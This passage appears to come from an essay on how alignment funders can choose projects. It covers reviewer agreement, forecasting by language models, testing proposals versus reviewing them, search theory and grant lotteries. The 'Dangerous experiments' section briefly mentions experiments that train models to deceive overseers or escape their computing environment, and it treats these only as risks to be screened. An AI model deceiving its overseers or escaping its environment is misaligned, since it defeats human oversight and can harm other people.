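Training reviewers has had mixed results. *Grant Peer Review* (2015) reports a study of 75 public health professors, some of whom watched a short video about the NIH scoring scale. Those who watched it agreed more with each other, including the experienced reviewers, but they were scoring summary descriptions rather than full proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials, which found no clear evidence that any training method works.

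Most of the disagreement seems to have come from how particular reviewers read particular applications. Stable habits, such as being consistently harsh, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and removing all differences in strictness would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Expert reviews showed about 15% more disagreement than panel members' reviews, perhaps because specialists notice more to argue about. Reviews done with more time and responsibility showed about 6% less disagreement.

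Adding reviewers works more predictably, provided they judge independently. How many a funder needs depends heavily on where it starts:

| Reliability of one review | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 16 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (Forscher's NIH proposals) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 (Australian grants) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.34 (full range of NIH applications) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

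If a careful review takes three hours, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, three reviews of a proposal cost $1,350 and sixteen cost $7,200. For 800 applications, about as many as the Alignment Project received, three reviews each would cost about $1.1 million and sixteen each about $5.8 million. Sixteen reviews each would also take 38,400 hours, which is more than 21 years of full-time work for one person, and Hazell counted only 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers in the field.

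A funder can get much of the benefit for less money by collecting three reviews of every proposal and adding more only for those near the funding line. If 150 of the 800 proposals received thirteen extra reviews, all the reviews together would cost about $2 million. This works only if three reviewers can recognise the clearly weak proposals, which they do better than they rank the strong ones.

### Alignment grants

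None of these studies measured agreement about alignment grants. SFF's 2025 round comes close, but its recommenders had different aims and budgets, so their disagreements can't be used to estimate how reliable reviewers are.

Agreement about alignment proposals may be low. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed least about a proposal's significance, and that it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on significance. Alignment researchers often disagree about which problems matter, and proposals for conceptual work depend on that question more than most. Reviewers in the study agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. Grantmakers who judge applicants may therefore agree more than those who judge plans, but they won't necessarily choose better.

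The Alignment Project kept about one application in eight after its first reading, a stricter cut than the 16% level at NeurIPS. If its assessors were as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, a second set would have replaced roughly two-thirds of the shortlist. Their actual consistency might have been higher or lower, since they were judging plans rather than papers and used different criteria.

A funder could measure how far its reviewers agree by sending a random tenth of its applications to a second set of reviewers, as NeurIPS did. This added about 10% to the conference's reviewing work. A funder with 800 applications would have 80 of them reviewed twice. Only about ten of those would make a shortlist as strict as the Alignment Project's, which is too few to show how much two shortlists overlap. The funder should compare the scores instead, because 80 pairs are enough to estimate a correlation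 of around 0.5 to within about 0.17.

High agreement would not show that the reviewers were choosing well. Cortes and Lawrence describe two committees that accept papers by the number of references each paper lists. The committees would agree almost perfectly, but the papers they chose might be no better than the rest. A funder also needs to know whether reviewers' scores predict how the research turns out.

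## Whether anyone can predict which projects will succeed

A review score has predictive validity if higher-scoring proposals go on to do better. The usual measure is the correlation between scores and a later outcome, such as citations or the result of an experiment.

Reviewers who disagree can still be informative together. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcome and the score that a very large group of reviewers would settle on. The average of a few reviewers then has

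validity = ρ × √(reliability of the average)

Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, and the average score of a very large number of reviewers would correlate with the project's outcome at ρ = 0.6. One reviewer's scores would then correlate with the outcome at 0.27, the average of three reviewers' scores at 0.39, and the average of sixteen at 0.54.

ρ is zero when reviewers agree on something irrelevant, as in Cortes and Lawrence's imaginary committees that count references. Hiring more such reviewers would make the funder more confident in the ranking without improving it.

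### NIH scores and later citations

The largest test of grant reviewers covers 137,215 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Two economists linked each grant to the papers, citations and patents that followed. NIH gives an application a percentile score that ranks it against others from the same panel, and lower scores are better. The average funded grant scored about 14. Grants that scored 10 points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents.

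Those figures adjust for the field, the year and the applicant's publications, past grants and institution. Adjusting for only field and year gives a citation gap of about 20%, so most of what the panels detected was not already evident from the applicant's record. They were best at spotting exceptional work, since a score 10 points worse went with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Among funded grants, considering the panels' scores as well as the applicant's record was no better than using the record alone to predict which grants would produce little-cited papers.

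*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better (lower is better), because by then NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% led to no citations.

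These results can be reconciled because scores can predict average citations without predicting much about any one project. Among the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A grant that scored 5 collected about 96 more citations, on average, than one that scored 15, when the typical grant had about 128. Grants with identical scores differed by far more than that. Scores may still be useful to a funder that makes thousands of awards, although changes in citation habits over the decades may explain part of the link between scores and citations.

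Both analyses cover a restricted range of scores, which shrinks correlations just as it shrinks reliability. Percentile scores for all applications have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 29, but for the grants in the second analysis it was only 5.6. Explaining 1% of the variation means a correlation of about 0.09. If scores and outcomes followed bell curves, this would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications. This correction is rough because citations are much more lopsided than a bell curve, but it suggests that restricted range hides some, but not much, of the reviewers' skill.

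No correction can supply the outcomes of rejected projects, because many never went ahead and others went ahead with different budgets. The data therefore cannot show whether panels turned down brilliant proposals. Comparing funded projects with rejected ones would not show this either, because funding changes what a project produces.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

A study can avoid this problem by carrying out ideas regardless of their scores. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with 43 ideas for prompting language models, six of them about safety. Human researchers wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Experts had already rated all of them on a ten-point scale.

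The team assigned the ideas at random to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the projects without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI.

| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
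| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A funder who relied on the first ratings would have favoured the AI ideas. Those ideas ended up slightly behind, though the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The ratings also predicted poorly within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With about twenty ideas in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.4, so these results don't rule out some predictive skill. Noise in the ratings would also weaken the correlations. If both sets had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

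The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Reviewers reading a plan often assumed the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". In the finished paper, they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked an obvious comparison. The people running the experiments also replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six of the AI projects, but excluding those projects did not change the result.

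The study's comparison of humans and AI is out of date because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. But reviewers still face the same problem, because anyone who scores a proposal has to imagine the results.

### Language models as forecasters

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts an easier question. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote picked the winner in 22 pairs, or 48.9%.

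The experts matched their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. It seems more likely that they had little idea which method would win, and little shared opinion about it, than that they agreed on wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, seven more than the experts, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Models without this training did no better than guessing. The team then tested the system on 33 then-unpublished comparisons from the projects in the ideation–execution study. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

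A year later, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026) trained a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the winner 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. However, they left out pairs with close scores, where a funder most needs help. Leaderboards and conference papers also contain few ideas that failed outright, since researchers rarely publish those.

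By October 2026, the best general models could make useful forecasts without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change.

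Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, with an R² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half their variation with the real results. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right for 69%. Accuracy depended heavily on the task, with Opus's R² ranging from 0.39 for recognising dog breeds to 0.94 for spotting toxic comments. All five models underestimated large changes.

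If forecasts and results follow bell curves, a model's top-ranked idea gives on average √R² times the gain from the best idea available, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus, this is 70%. But Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse so that results would vary widely, and a wider spread raises R². The figure would probably be lower for a funder choosing among proposals that all aim at improvement.

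In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested that harder kind of choice. Six models read seven new papers on language processing, and each time proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' forecasts were better than using the average pass rate. A model's top-ranked experiment was also more likely than a random pick to be the one that AI auditors valued most, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had proposed first.

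### Research taste

"Research taste" is researchers' term for the ability to choose good problems and experiments before seeing the results. Part of this ability is prediction. Someone who can foresee that an experiment will fail can skip it and reach a good result with less compute.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured research taste by how much compute it saved. They gave eight research problems to AI models and 24 human experts. Each participant chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. If the best expert on a problem needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20 to reach the same score, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

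Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments after seeing earlier results from the same project. Their predictions closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that nothing would change and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

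These tasks had a clear score, which many alignment problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison could still see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the choice of which problem to work on.

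Forecasting success isn't enough to choose a problem, because a funder who backed only the projects most likely to succeed would get many safe experiments with predictable results. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set demanding thresholds and passed them in 25% of their sound experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 passed theirs in 52%. But the two GPT models proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Half of all sound experiments that missed their threshold still produced informative evidence.

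*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) therefore treats choosing the next direction as a separate task from forecasting an outcome. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human researchers went on to do. The models were fairly good at finding the directions that people pursued and worse at turning them into concrete methods. Experts who didn't know the source of the ideas thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success. Their ratings are also forecasts, and the ideation–execution study gives some reason to treat them with caution.

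### What forecasts can add for alignment

The value of a forecast depends on its validity, meaning the correlation between scores and outcomes, and on how selective the funder is. The Alignment Project funded 60 of about 800 applications. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, being that selective raises the average outcome of funded projects by 1.89 standard deviations times the validity of the scores, compared with choosing at random.

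| Correlation with the outcome | Where a similar figure comes from | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | NIH scores among the top fifth of applications | 0.17 |
| 0.19 | The same, corrected for restricted range | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | Kimi K3 on changes to machine-learning programs | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | Opus 5.5 on the same changes | 1.32 |
| 1.00 | Perfect foresight | 1.89 |

Even the smallest of these gains can be worth having when a few projects produce most of the value. NIH grants received an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a gain of 0.17 standard deviations is about 98 citations, or a third of the average.

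The higher rows are plausible only for alignment work that a computer can score. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes one such case, in which a forecaster estimates whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a particular kind of bad behaviour. On a benchmark covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, the forecaster does well above chance without running the model. A lab could use forecasts like these to drop risky data before training.

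Even this kind of work may be hard for people to predict. Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers for ideas, and the researchers presumably submitted ones they expected to work. Yet on three of the seven faults they tackled, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability. The scoring was strict, however, and the researchers had only one attempt each.

Nobody has measured how well anyone can predict which conceptual projects will succeed, and measuring it would be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. They measure proxies, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results matter. A forecaster could therefore predict every test result correctly but misjudge which tests bear on safety. For reviewers of such proposals, a reasonable guess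 is that scores correlate with success at 0.1 to 0.2, as they do at NIH. Even that may be generous, given how little reviewers agree about a project's significance. At that correlation, choosing projects by score would capture a tenth to a fifth of what perfect foresight could add.

Funders could replace part of this guess with data. Before each award, reviewers could record their estimate of the chance of an outcome that anyone can check in a year or two, such as whether a method still works on a larger model. With the Alignment Project's 60 grants, funders could estimate the correlation between forecasts and outcomes only to within about 0.25, which is too imprecise to distinguish modest skill from none. If funders pooled 400 grants, they could estimate it to within 0.1.

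## When to run an experiment instead of judging the proposal

If an agent can carry out a proposal in a few days, a funder can pay for the experiment instead of predicting its result. Whether this saves money depends mostly on how much work people have to do afterwards.

### What a review and a run cost

Suppose three reviewers each spend five hours on a proposal, again at $150 an hour. Their reviews cost $2,250. An agent that works on the idea for 40 hours costs $880 at the April study's rate of $22 an hour, which includes compute. Having an expert spend ten hours checking the agent's code and results adds $1,500, which brings the total to $2,380, slightly more than the reviews.

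Testing every proposal therefore saves money only if the funder also limits the checking, for example by letting automatic scores decide which results an expert looks at. With 800 proposals, the costs would be:

| What the funder does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pays for three five-hour reviews of every proposal | $1.80 million |
| Runs every proposal and checks every result | $1.90 million |
| Runs every proposal and checks the best 100 results | $0.85 million |
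| Reads each proposal for half an hour, runs 400 and checks 50 | $0.49 million |

At these prices, testing every proposal costs less than reviewing every proposal if experts check fewer than 91% of the results. If a review takes three hours instead of five, that limit drops to 31%. These figures exclude the cost of building the agents' environment and choosing a fair score. Testing looks best when many proposals address the same problem and can share that work.

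In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and published 372 groups of related results (DeBardeleben 2026, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*). An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so nobody had to guess in advance which problems the model could solve. A computer can check many of the proofs, but it can rarely check the results of alignment experiments so completely.

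### The value of information

A cheap test is a poor buy if it tells the funder nothing useful. Economists measure usefulness by the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker sees the evidence first:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after seeing the evidence − expected value of the best choice now

Suppose a funder is considering a $100,000 grant to develop a training method that it thinks has a 20% chance of working. A working method would be worth $400,000 and a failed one nothing. The grant would bring in $80,000 on average, less than it costs, so the funder should say no. A test that was always right would be worth $60,000, because one time in five it would lead to a grant with a net benefit of $300,000.

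Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the agent's experiment succeeds for 80% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't, it is worth $40,000. If reviewers recommend 50% of the methods that work and 30% of those that don't, their advice is worth $6,000. If they recommend only 40% of the methods that work and still 30% of those that don't, their advice is worth nothing, because the methods they recommend would on average be worth exactly what they cost.

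I made up these percentages to show the method.

With numbers like these, a $130 price difference between reviewing a proposal and running the experiment matters much less than how well each one distinguishes good methods from bad ones. Some experiments don't distinguish them at all. The automated-science essay *what if we make research compute-bound?* (2026) points out that a research system can run thousands of experiments and still learn almost nothing.

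### Weitzman's search rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out which options to investigate, and in what order, when each investigation costs money. It models the options as closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown reward X and costs c to open. The searcher can stop at any time and keeps only the best reward found.

Every box has a reservation value z, which solves

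c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box when the searcher already holds a reward of z. At the reservation value, this gain equals the cost of opening the box. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best reward found is higher than the z of every box still closed.

Suppose a project has a 2% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing. If a test costs c, then c = 0.02 × (100 − z), so z = 100 − 50c. Cutting the cost of a test from 1.5 to 0.1 raises z from 25 to 95. A searcher with an endless supply of such projects would need 50 tests on average to find one success, which would cost 75 in total at 1.5 per test and 5 at 0.1.

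Cheaper tests can also change which project should go first. Here is the same long shot beside a safer project with a 50% chance of a payoff of 60:

| Cost of a test | z of the safer project | z of the long shot | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 57 | 25 | Safer project |
| 0.5 | 59 | 75 | Long shot |
| 0.1 | 59.8 | 95 | Long shot |

A searcher who gets 60 from the safer project should stop there if a test costs 1.5, but should go on to test the long shot if a test costs 0.1.

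If a project costs c and has a chance p of a payoff R, then z = R − c/p, as long as the average payoff pR is greater than c. As the cost approaches zero, z approaches R, so the chance of success matters less. This helps funders, because reviewers are bad at predicting success. Suppose they put the long shot's chance at 2% when it is really 1%. At a cost of 1.5, the test loses money on average, because the average payoff is only 1. At a cost of 0.1, the mistake hardly matters, because the reviewers' z is 95 and the true z is 90.

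Someone still has to estimate how much a method would help if it worked. This estimate matters more when tests are cheap, and it is the judgement reviewers tend to agree on least.

Weitzman's own example shows how far his rule can depart from ordinary judgement. A company can develop either of two technologies for the same purpose. Alpha costs 15, takes one year, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At 10% interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, because if omega succeeds, it never has to pay for alpha. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

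The advantage is small, and a company that can afford only one project loses it and should choose alpha. A funder that can pay for only one test should therefore prefer the project with the best average result, while one that can pay for hundreds can start with long shots.

Weitzman also noted that his rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, that the searcher opens them one at a time, and that only the best reward counts. In alignment research, one failure often makes similar ideas look worse, and funders can run tests in parallel and use several successful methods together. So the rule's exact ordering of tests may be wrong, but lower costs still make more long shots worth testing.

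### Many small tests or a few large ones

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can test a few ideas thoroughly or many ideas roughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies this choice for companies that show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. A few large tests are best when most of the gains come from modest improvements, but many small tests are better when most come from rare, very large successes, because even a rough test can detect a huge effect.

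Whether to run an experiment or judge the proposal depends on α, a number that describes how quickly large effects become rare. Effects at least twice as large are four times as rare when α is 2, and sixteen times as rare when α is 4. A lower α means a "fatter tail", with more of the value in extreme successes.

The noise in a test with n users is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose a firm adopts only ideas whose measured effects stand far above the noise. It will then catch the ideas whose true effects exceed some multiple of 1/√n. Adding up their value gives, for small tests,

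value of a test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

Suppose the firm tests twice as many ideas with half as many users each. If α is 2, each test keeps 71% of its value and the total rises by 41%. If α is 4, each test keeps 35% and the total falls by 29%. If α is 3, the total stays the same.

An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), gives detailed figures for 1,466 tests on Microsoft's Bing search engine. The tests averaged about 20 million users each. For Bing's main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.15. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a test with one million users would capture 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18% if the extra ideas were as good as the others.

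They had some reason to think the extra ideas would be as good. In one part of Bing, staff screened ideas before testing them on users and rejected about a fifth. A preliminary analysis suggested that the screening scores did little to predict how ideas performed with users.

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) mentions similar fat tails at Facebook and eBay. Nobody has measured α for alignment research. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to it, because a score capped at 100% can't have a fat tail even if the methods behind it differ enormously in value.

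Bing's two measures of long-run user engagement had an α of about 4, which favours large tests, and its engineers considered these measures more important. But the measurements were very noisy. For one of them, the results varied no more than the average margin of error would produce, so the estimate of α is weak. Labs may have the same problem if they want to measure how a model behaves over months of use.

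*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) concludes that, if tests cost nothing, firms should test many more ideas, use smaller samples and accept weaker evidence than the usual 5% significance level requires. For alignment, weak evidence is a better reason to run a second test than to change how a lab trains its models.

### How cheap experiments changed venture capital

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, have already seen the cost of experiments fall suddenly. Until 2006, internet founders had to buy servers before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. Amazon then began renting out computing by the hour, so founders could try an idea first and pay for more capacity if people wanted it.

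*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compares industries that benefited from rented computing, such as software and online retail, with others, such as drugs and semiconductors. The data cover 8,961 companies that raised a first round of funding between 2002 and 2010. In the industries that benefited, first rounds became about 20% smaller relative to the others. Companies that survived at least three years still raised as much in total as before, so investors had mainly moved their spending to a later stage, when they knew more.

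Investors also nearly doubled the number of new companies they backed each year in these industries, without a matching rise in second investments. They took fewer board seats and chose younger, less experienced founders. More of the companies failed, but those that raised a second round gained almost 20% more value between rounds than similar companies elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues take this as a sign that investors were backing more long shots and not simply worse companies, since good early news raises the value of a long shot more than that of a safer bet.

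Their model shows why. An investor pays X for a first stage that succeeds with probability p. After a success, the investor can pay Y for a second stage, which has a probability s of producing a company worth V. The first stage is worth paying for only if

p > X / (sV − Y)

Suppose the second stage costs $10 million (Y) and has a 40% chance (s) of earning $100 million (V). If the first stage costs $4 million, the company needs at least a 13.3% chance of early success to break even. If the first stage costs $2 million, a 6.7% chance is enough.

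The change left inexperienced founders with less guidance from their investors when they probably needed it most. A growing share of the money also went to companies whose prospects investors could assess quickly and cheaply, which left a smaller share for complex technologies whose early tests cost more and revealed less. Alignment funders could similarly come to favor methods that an agent can test in a weekend over conceptual work.

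### Spending in stages

The option to stop can turn a bad investment into a good one. In the example above, suppose the chance of early success is 20%. An investor who had to commit all $14 million at the start would have an 8% chance of owning a company worth $100 million, and would lose $6 million on average. An investor who could stop after the first $4 million would gain $2 million on average. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) argues that investors can learn what a new technology is worth only through a sequence of investments like this.

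An alignment funder could do the same with 800 proposals. It could give each one a 40-hour agent run, for $704,000 in total, have experts check the best 100 results for $150,000, and then try the best 20 at a larger scale. If each of these larger trials cost $11,800, as much as ByteDance's post-training project, they would add $236,000. The total would be about $1.1 million, compared with $1.8 million for reviewing every proposal. DeBardeleben expects much of science to select in two steps like this, with broad, cheap searches by machines followed by stricter choices about scarce equipment and human attention.

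At each stage the funder has to divide its money between exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) and exploitation (putting more into whatever looks best so far). Exploration is most useful early, while the funder still has money to act on what it learns.

The funder also needs a stopping rule, and it's safer to set it in advance. The $8,000 that ByteDance's agents spent on their last six points would pay for nine new 40-hour agent runs, so continuing made sense only if those six points were worth more than trying nine new ideas. Someone who stops at the first impressive score will often stop at a lucky one, so the rule should require a repeat run before the funder spends much more.

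### An allocation rule for agents

*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated researcher that allocates its tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in stages. One agent writes research plans and another carries them out, and the two share a single token budget. The system stores its plans in a tree, in which each branch holds variations of an earlier plan.

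To decide what to work on next, PrimeScientist moves down the tree and picks among the branches at random, with better branches more likely to win. The weight of a branch is

- Q^k if the system has tested it, where Q is the average score of the plans tested in that branch
- (Q₀ × √P)^k if it hasn't, where Q₀ is the average score of the parent branch and P is the planning agent's estimate of how promising the new plan is

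The exponent k is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget that remains, up to a maximum of 10. Suppose two tested branches have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6. With the full budget left, k is 1 and the better branch has a 57% chance of being selected. That chance rises to 64% with half the budget left and 95% with a tenth left. The system therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on its best ideas near the end.

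Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, an agent that keeps improving a single line of work. On 12 tasks where agents tried to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist earned a 10.3% higher average reward (0.774 against 0.702) and made 50.6% fewer attempts with the same token budget.

Much of that gain came from one task. Without that task, the advantage in reward shrinks to 3.7%. Each system also had only one search per task, and AutoResearch hit a limit of 30 attempts on four of the 12 tasks. In a separate test on six programming tasks, with three searches each, the two systems earned the same reward, and PrimeScientist made about 24% fewer attempts. The reduction in attempts therefore looks more dependable than the increase in reward.

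Yu and colleagues also changed only the rule for choosing plans. Across eight tasks, their rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always picking the best branch and 0.546 for picking at random. Random choice did surprisingly well, which suggests that having several decent plans to choose from may matter more than the exact rule.

PrimeScientist makes fewer attempts but spends the tokens it saves on planning, so the bill for the model doesn't shrink. A planning step can use about as many tokens as an experiment. Planning saves money when the experiment itself is expensive. In a project like ByteDance's, avoiding half the training runs could save thousands of dollars. When a run costs a few dollars, as in Anthropic's August study, it may be better to plan less and test more.

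### Dangerous experiments

Some alignment experiments could do harm, such as training a model to deceive its overseers or to break out of its computing environment. Weitzman's rule can include a probability q that a test causes an accident which ends the search and wipes out its rewards:

c = (1 − q) × E[max(X − z, 0)] − qz

For the long shot with a test cost of 0.1, a 1% risk of such an accident lowers z from 95 to 63. This drop reflects only the rewards the searcher loses. If an accident also harms other people, the funder has to add the expected harm to the cost of the test. The long shot's expected payoff is 2, so a 0.1% chance of causing harm worth 2,000 would cancel it even if compute were free.

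Testing everything also makes small risks add up. If each of 800 experiments had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one would be 55%. A funder should therefore have someone screen proposals for danger before any agent runs them, even if nobody reviews their quality. Screening for danger is a narrower task than judging whether an idea is good, and most proposals should pass quickly. DeBardeleben stresses that an institution stays responsible for the outcome when it lets an agent run an experiment.

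### Projects that can't be split

Staged spending needs a first stage that costs much less than the whole project. Software founders got such a stage when they could rent computing, but some alignment projects have no equivalent. A new research group has to hire people, and good researchers may not leave secure jobs for a two-week trial. A training method that works only on very large models will look useless on small ones.

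Funders can sometimes test one assumption behind a project first. Before paying for a large training run, they could check whether the effect grows across three smaller models. They can also make part of a grant conditional, as Coefficient did with Resolution. But if the first informative result arrives only after most of the money has been spent, stopping saves little, and the funder has to rely on its judgement of the people and the plan.

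### Benefits that no short test reveals

A test is useless if good and bad projects are equally likely to pass it. An agent can't find out in 40 hours whether a new definition of honesty will influence the field in five years, or whether a model will stay trustworthy after months of work.

Even a fairly inaccurate short test is useful if it predicts success better than reviewers do, and their scores may correlate with success at 0.1 to 0.2 for conceptual work. If a short test correlated with lasting benefit at 0.3, choosing 60 of 800 projects by its results would raise the average outcome by 0.57 standard deviations. Choosing them by reviewer scores with a correlation of 0.15 would raise it by 0.28. This comparison assumes that the test stays as accurate once agents start working to pass it, but their efforts may make it less accurate.

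Where no test is more informative than the reviewers' judgement, the funder can still pay for a project on that judgement alone. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) extends Weitzman's problem to a searcher who may take a box without opening it. This saves the cost of inspection but risks a disappointing reward, and it can change both the order of the search and when to stop. For conceptual work, a funder could pay for the first six months based on the proposal, then ask reviewers to judge a draft before paying for the rest.

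## Awarding grants by lottery

When a funder can't tell the better proposals from the worse ones through short tests or review, it can award grants by lottery. In a full lottery, every eligible proposal has the same chance of a grant. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the weak proposals, and the funder draws winners at random from some or all of the rest.

Partial lotteries differ in how much they leave to chance. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, draws winners from all applications that pass a quality threshold. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only to break ties between proposals near the funding line. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from a coalition that wants to reform research assessment, also covers "pre-lotteries", in which people enter a draw for the right to submit a full proposal.

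### The case for chance

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued for a partial lottery because panels can't reliably rank the best proposals and because bias affects their decisions, especially when money is short. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) made a similar case to neuroscientists.

Reviewers struggle to rank reasonably good proposals. According to the slides for *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, 9% of proposals in a set of Australian data always won funding, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did, depending on the reviewers. So luck mattered for about three-quarters of the proposals that had any chance of winning.

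Poor ranking doesn't justify a lottery by itself. If scores in the middle group are pure noise, a funder that picks the highest ones is already choosing at random, and its projects will be as good on average as if it had drawn lots. The benefit of an open lottery has to come from lower costs, fairer treatment, more unusual projects or what the funder can learn.

Applicants do most of the work in a grant round. In a German scheme for university teaching, applicants and their collaborators reported spending 72 hours on each full proposal, while a review took under two hours. The Australian slides use the term "Szilard point" for the point at which getting a grant costs as much as the grant is worth. In one of their examples, a $25,000 fellowship attracted up to 160 applications. That is $156 per application, or about an hour of an expert's time at the $150 rate that Anthropic paid. A partial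 lottery spares reviewers the final ranking, but applicants still have to write proposals for reviewers to read.

A draw can't favour men, famous universities or friends of the panel. But reviewers can still be biased when they decide which proposals meet the quality threshold, and a lottery doesn't help people who never apply. The philosopher Jamie Shaw thinks lotteries are probably fairer than peer review, but not entirely fair.

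### How competition uses up the value of grants

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant round as a contest. Each researcher has an idea worth v to science and decides how much work to put into a proposal. A stronger proposal is more likely to win but takes more time away from research. Winning may also bring a private reward, v₀, such as a promotion, which does nothing for science. Writing helps to sharpen the idea, so the researcher gets back a fraction k of the cost. She chooses the strength of proposal that maximises

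(v₀ + v) × chance of winning − (1 − k) × cost of writing

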